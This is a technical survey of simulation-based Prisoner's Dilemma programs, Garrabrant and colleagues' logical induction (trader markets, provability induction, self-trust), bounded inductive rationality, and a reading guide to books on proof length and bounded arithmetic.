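The program needs no proof system and has no threshold. It treats two opponents alike if they behave alike, and it can deal with programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. It can also handle a failed search by running it. Against CupodTrollBot(k), it would run the whole search, find that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and cooperate too. This takes time exponential in k if CupodTrollBot tries every string, but it doesn't require a proof of consistency.

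The tradeoff is that εGroundedFairBot can be exploited, because it sometimes cooperates without examining its opponent. With the payoffs we used for FairBot and ε = 0.05, DefectBot gets 3 points one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise. That averages 1.1 points, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

The method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For ε = 0.05 this is 1.9, so the simulations can multiply forever. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but a program that observes a defection may be unable to tell whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else.

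Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 3, for example, it runs all the programs, including itself, on three copies of the list, which are missing the first number, the first two and the first three. The counts in these simulations are 2, 1 and 0. A program with a count of 0 acts without simulating anyone, so the simulations end. They provide something like the history of a repeated game, which a program can use to decide whom to punish.

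With a shared list, programs of this kind can achieve any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player to. Without a shared list, they still achieve more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based programs can in that case achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's comparison of source code can.

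Halting with probability 1 also doesn't guarantee a finite expected running time. For small ε the expected time is infinite, because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the count and large counts are not rare enough to offset that growth. A proof search with budget k may take exponentially long, but it always stops after checking a fixed number of strings.

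## From 2016: polynomial-time limits in logical induction

DupocBot(k)'s proof search gives a yes-or-no answer, so a failed search doesn't indicate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. Levine points out that a program facing unfamiliar code may need some degree of confidence before any proof is available. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a way to assign probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

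The ordinary laws of probability don't allow this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is a theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. By the laws of probability, a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, they must be certain of its negation. But 10% seems the right probability for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950.

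### A market in sentences

Logical induction divides time into days. A deductive process is a program that outputs a growing list of sentences, finitely many each day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n symbols.

Each day, every sentence has a price between $0 and $1, which we read as its probability. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A trader is a program that places an order each day, such as "buy three shares in φ and sell two in ψ".

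We value a trader's shares in unsettled sentences separately in each plausible world. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the deductive process's list true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

Suppose a share of 1 + 1 = 2 costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one a day. If the sentence joins the list on day 100, the trader's net worth never falls below −$50. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows without limit and it exploits the market.

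A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬φ costs 50 cents, buying both costs 90 cents and pays $1 in every plausible world, even if PA neither proves nor refutes φ.

The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market if a program can compute the trader's orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

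The size of a trader's order may also depend on current prices, but only continuously, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at a particular price. To see why this restriction is needed, let χₙ be a sentence, built with the diagonal lemma, that expresses "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise χₙ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between, and the market can set that price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

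### Where polynomial time enters

The different parts of the theory have different computational limits:

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Trader | computes its order for day n in time polynomial in n |
| Sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … | a program writes out φₙ in time polynomial in n |
| Deductive process | computable |
| Logical inductor | computable |

The second limit applies to the theorems about sequences of sentences, and it restricts only the time needed to write each sentence down. Proving the sentence, or running a program it mentions, may take any amount of time.

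A logical inductor can't itself run in polynomial time. If a program could compute its prices that fast, a trader, which is also allowed polynomial time, could run the program first and learn the exact price of χₙ. It could then buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. The continuity rule would not prevent this, because the order would be a fixed number worked out in advance. Each trade would earn at least 50 cents. By waiting until the deductive process settled one χₙ before trading on another, the trader would never risk more than 50 cents, so it would exploit the market.

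Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient, but it is not essential to the theory. They say that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would make the inductor faster but less capable. The inductor would cover fewer patterns. For example, a trader limited to linear time cannot buy shares in φₙ if just writing φₙ down takes n² operations.

### How the published algorithm sets its prices

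The algorithm combines the traders into one and then finds prices at which this combined trader can earn almost nothing.

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the first n programs, stopping each one when it reaches the number of operations its polynomial allows. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list.
2. It gives each trader a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, in separate copies, and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget in a plausible world.
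3. It adds up the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The combined trader's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, since it contains a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its other components have limited losses. Because the combined trader's gain is bounded, no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

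Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying one list of fractions after another and checking each against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. For just 60 sentences, each list must be checked against about 10¹⁸ labellings.

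Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and fractions, and elsewhere they call it "abysmal".

### Theorems whose proofs take too long to find

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove that it always does. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down, and PA can prove it by tracing the program's run on input n. Suppose also that the shortest proof of φₙ has 2ⁿ symbols, so that φₙ first appears on the deductive process's list on day 2ⁿ.

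| n | Day on which φₙ joins the list |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ |

What will φₙ cost on day n, long before its proof appears? Consider this trader:

1. Wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Hold the share until φₙ joins the list. It is then worth $1 in every plausible world, a gain of more than 10 cents.
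3. Start again.

The trader owns at most one unsettled share at a time, so it never risks more than 90 cents. If φₙ cost less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the trader would profit infinitely often and exploit the market. In a logical inductor, φₙ can therefore cost less than 90 cents on day n for only finitely many n. The same argument works for 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, so the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1.

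The trader needs two adjustments to comply with the rules. Its purchases must vary continuously with the price, so it buys a fraction of a share when the price is just under 90 cents and a whole share only when the price is a little lower. It also can't always check in polynomial time whether φₙ has joined the list, so it spends a limited number of operations on this check each day and may detect the addition late. The delay postpones its next purchase but loses it no money.

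The result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction, holds for every sequence of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however fast the proofs grow. They compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After enough claims have turned out correct, one can reasonably trust the next before seeing a proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the general reason: if prices ignored a pattern that some polynomial-time method can detect, a trader could use that method to exploit the market.

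Related theorems cover sentences whose truth is harder to predict. In the example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input n add up to nearly $1 for large n, even if nothing indicates which is true. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

But the argument gives no useful information about when prices become accurate. If the trader buys its first share on day 10, it must wait until day 1,024 to buy a second, which pays off on day 2¹⁰²⁴. The criterion doesn't limit how long a trader can take to profit, so even this trader is enough to rule out permanently low prices. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders could profit sooner, but they chose this one to make the proofs easy.

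### Confidence that a theory is consistent

Let T be a consistent theory and f any computable function, however fast it grows. The sentences Con_T(f(n)) are easy to write down, because each can contain the definition of f instead of the value f(n). T proves each one, because there are only finitely many strings to check. By provability induction, the price of Con_T(f(n)) on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

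If T is PA and f(n) is 2ⁿ, Pudlák's lower bound implies that the proof of Con_T(f(n)) cannot appear before about day 2ⁿ/n², ignoring constants. For n = 100, that is about day 10²⁶. For all sufficiently large n, the price is high long before the proof appears, though the theorem doesn't guarantee a high price on day 100.

The same holds for the consistency of stronger theories. If ZF is consistent, PA can prove each Con_ZF(f(n)) by checking strings, so an inductor based on PA also gives these sentences prices that approach $1. This happens whether or not PA has polynomial-length proofs of them, which is the question behind Pudlák's main conjecture.

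Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these two results are not impressive on their own. A program that labeled every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well, but it would mislabel an inconsistent theory until then. They also prove that if a program can write out a sequence of inconsistent theories in polynomial time, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the contradictions are extremely long.

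These results are compatible with Gödel's second theorem, which rules out a proof of the single sentence "for all n, Con_T(n)". A high price is not a proof, and the theorem about Con_T(f(n)) concerns a different sentence each day. The price of the general sentence does not approach $1, and when T is PA, it converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, as does the price of any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

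To see why, suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards $0. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but would own more and more shares. PA does not refute the sentence, so on every day there is a plausible world in which each of these shares is worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. If the price rose towards $1, a trader could do the same by selling.

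The prices of Con_PA(1), Con_PA(2), Con_PA(3) and so on all converge to $1, but the price of "for all n, Con_PA(n)" does not, because the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of settling the sentences that PA leaves open. In some of these, PA has a contradiction whose length is a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary number. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a general statement after seeing that every instance is true. However, no computable method can do this for all general statements while its probabilities also become fully consistent in the limit.

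Logical induction could also help with DupocBot's matches against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot(n) cooperates with DupocBot(n) for every n, but DupocBot(n) may be unable to prove this within n symbols. Each of these sentences is still a theorem of T, because T can trace the run. The sentences are also easy to write down, so a logical inductor would give "CupodTrollBot(n) cooperates with DupocBot(n)" a price close to $1 for all large n. A program that acted on this price could cooperate without a proof of consistency. But it would lose FairBot's guarantee of never cooperating with a defector, because a logical inductor can give a false sentence a high price on any finite number of days.

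### What self-trust means for a logical inductor

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. A reasoner that accepts only what T proves therefore cannot, in general, endorse its own future proofs. Logical inductors have a weaker form of self-trust, which concerns their future prices.

Roughly, if we ask on day n how probable φₙ is, given that its price on some later day f(n) will be above p, the answer is at least about p. This holds even if φₙ is cheap today. To state the theorem precisely, let Wₙ be 0 if the later price is p or less, and let it rise continuously to 1 as the later price climbs slightly above p. Then

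expected value of (φₙ · Wₙ) ≥ p · expected value of Wₙ,

up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Here φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and we calculate the expected values from the prices on day n. Suppose p is 0.95 and the inductor gives a 50% chance that the later price will be clearly above 95 cents. It then gives a probability of at least about 47.5% that this happens and φₙ is true.

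The threshold has to be gradual. Let ψₙ express "the price of ψₙ on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, ψₙ is false, and T can prove this implication. So the probability of ψₙ, given a later price of at least 50 cents, should be close to 0, but a sharp threshold would require it to be at least 50%. With a gradual threshold, the later price will be so close to 50 cents that Wₙ is almost 0, so the inequality requires almost nothing.

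Self-trust avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't require T to prove any statement of the form □φ → φ. It is an approximate inequality between prices, proved outside T. It also allows for mistakes, since a later price of 95 cents leaves a 5% chance that the sentence is false. By a related theorem, today's price of φₙ is approximately equal to today's expectation of its later price. So once n is large, an inductor won't give φₙ a low price today if its expectation of the later price is high.

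### Objections about rates and running time

The main objection is that the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. We could set every price to $0 for the first million days, and all the theorems would still hold. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a reasoner that stops after a million days.

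The bounded form of Löb's theorem also leaves its threshold unspecified, but one could in principle work it out for a given proof system. For logical inductors, however, no algorithm can calculate, for every theorem and every margin (such as 1 cent), a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1.

If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to decide whether T proves an arbitrary sentence φ. We would search for a proof of φ and, in parallel, for a margin and a day such that the day is later than the one the algorithm gives for that margin, but φ's price is still further below $1 than the margin allows. Finding these would show that φ isn't a theorem. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to less than $1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide this for every sentence. The argument only rules out an algorithm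 that works for all theorems, so it doesn't exclude useful rates for restricted classes of sentences.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises the theory for placing no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and for giving no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. The published algorithm also cannot be directed towards a question of interest, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

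Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never intended logical inductors for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and favours simple ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but the idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They suggest a similar experiment for logic, in which researchers would choose a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. In 2016 they described this as untested, and the comparison with Solomonoff's theory is a reason to try it but not evidence that it would work.

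### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to decisions. They argue that we can only ask for good behaviour in the limit, because no theory could tell us how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. This is a reasonable argument against demanding a completely general theory, but it doesn't rule out guarantees for particular kinds of problem.

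In their setting, an agent faces a new set of options in each round, chooses one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also estimates the reward in advance. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The theory considers a fixed class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

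- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take a known amount xₜ or receive the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. For large t the digit is too hard to calculate. One hypothesis recommends taking xₜ and promises xₜ. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can't reject this hypothesis forever, and its estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so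 it can't reject this one forever either. The same holds for a promise of 0.499, and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate is therefore at least xₜ and at least 1/2. By the first condition, the agent must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must choose the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known amount when xₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The theory also applies to a decision that resembles the sentence χₙ. The agent can take a guaranteed 1/2, or an alternative that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the guaranteed 1/2, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice in advance. If it were going to take the 1/2, the alternative would be worth 1 and it should switch, but if it switched, the alternative would be worth 0. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction by learning from its rewards. The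 hypothesis that recommends the guaranteed 1/2 and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. It can earn that much only by taking the guaranteed 1/2 in almost every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet their criterion. They also prove that when two such agents play a game, their behaviour can converge to any coordinated combination of strategies that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents can therefore converge to mutual cooperation without proving anything about each other. They can also converge to mutual defection, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn to cooperate.

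## 1986 to 2026: textbooks and surveys for learning the subject

No single textbook covers this subject. The main results on proof length are in a handbook chapter, half a dozen books cover bounded arithmetic, and the bounded form of Löb's theorem has so far appeared only in papers and a computer-checked proof. Someone who knows first-order logic and has worked through a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems can follow most of this material. The main nuisance is that different authors use the same symbols for different things.

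### Proof length

The slides of Buss's 2021 lecture, free on his university website, are the shortest introduction. They cover consistency statements for proofs of length up to n, Gödel's 1936 note and his letter to von Neumann, and they sketch proofs instead of giving them in full. From the start, Buss uses separate notation for the number of symbols in a proof and the number of steps. He opens with Gottlob Frege's 1893 remark that one can easily make a proof look short on paper by skipping intermediate steps.

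The next survey is Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs*, written for the *Handbook of Proof Theory* (1998) and free on his website. It is about 80 pages long, and few readers will need all of it.

| Question | Section | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| How do symbols, lines and formula size compare as measures? | 2 | 549 |
| How can one define truth for short formulas with short definitions? | 3 | 555 |
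| Can a proof with few lines contain huge formulas? | 4 | 564 |
| How much longer do proofs get without the cut rule? | 5 | 573 |
| How long is a theory's proof of its own consistency up to n? | 6 | 577 |
| How much does a stronger theory shorten proofs? | 7 | 585 |
| What do we know about proofs in propositional logic? | 8 and 9 | 590 |
| How do those proofs relate to bounded arithmetic? | 10 | 619 |

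Pudlák's sections 2, 3 and 6 come to about 23 pages and contain what a reader needs for the bounded Löb theorem. It helps to read section 3 before section 6, because the upper bound in section 6 depends on the short truth definitions in section 3. In section 2, Pudlák mistakenly calls the set of propositional tautologies NP-complete, though he correctly calls it coNP-complete in the introduction.

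In his chapter, Pudlák assumes some familiarity with cut elimination and refers readers to the first two chapters of the *Handbook* for it. His conjectures about the consistency of stronger theories came later, so his survey *Incompleteness in the finite domain* is worth reading next.

### Bounded arithmetic

*An Introduction to Feasible Mathematics and Bounded Arithmetic for Computer Scientists* (Li 2025) covers only Cook's theory PV, but in great detail. It grew out of a reading group at MIT and is free under a Creative Commons licence. Li first describes informally what a feasible proof is, then defines PV and shows how to program in it, with pairs, lists and eventually a small imperative language. As an example, he replaces the usual textbook proof that Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm is correct, which uses induction on the number of rounds, with a different proof that is feasible.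 The last chapter connects PV with propositional proofs.

Li leaves out first-order theories such as S¹₂ and theories for complexity classes smaller than P. Oliveira's survey, also free and from 2025, defines PV₁, S¹₂ and some stronger theories, but concentrates on which complexity bounds they can prove. It is much faster to read than Li but assumes more complexity theory.

Readers who would rather begin with logic can use *Logic, Peano Arithmetic, and Bounded Arithmetic* (Chen and Mutreja, 2025), a set of notes on a lecture in Toniann Pitassi's course at Columbia University. The notes start from the definition of a formal language. In *Bounded Arithmetic II*, Buss (2019) explains the idea behind the field: a feasible proof that a function is total should provide a feasible way to compute it, and a feasible proof of a universal statement should provide a feasible way to verify each instance.

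The books are harder, and they have different purposes:

- Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic* (1986), a revised version of his doctoral thesis, is the original account of S¹₂ and the witnessing theorem. It is still a good place to read the proofs in full.
- *Metamathematics of First-Order Arithmetic* (1993), by Petr Hájek and Pudlák, treats PA and its fragments and reaches bounded arithmetic only in its last chapter. It suits a logician who wants to see how the weak theories relate to PA, and it is the best of these books on definable cuts.
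- Krajíček's *Bounded Arithmetic, Propositional Logic, and Complexity Theory* (1995) has fifteen chapters. The early ones review complexity theory, propositional logic and bounded arithmetic. Chapter 7 is on witnessing theorems, chapter 9 on translating arithmetic into propositional formulas, and chapter 14 on optimal proof systems.
- *Logical Foundations of Proof Complexity* (2010), by Cook and Phuong Nguyen, builds a separate theory for each of many complexity classes within P. A draft is free online.
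- Krajíček's *Proof Complexity* (2019) is mainly about propositional proofs and is the more up-to-date of his two general books. His *Proof Complexity Generators* (2025) is a specialised research monograph on candidates for tautologies without short proofs.
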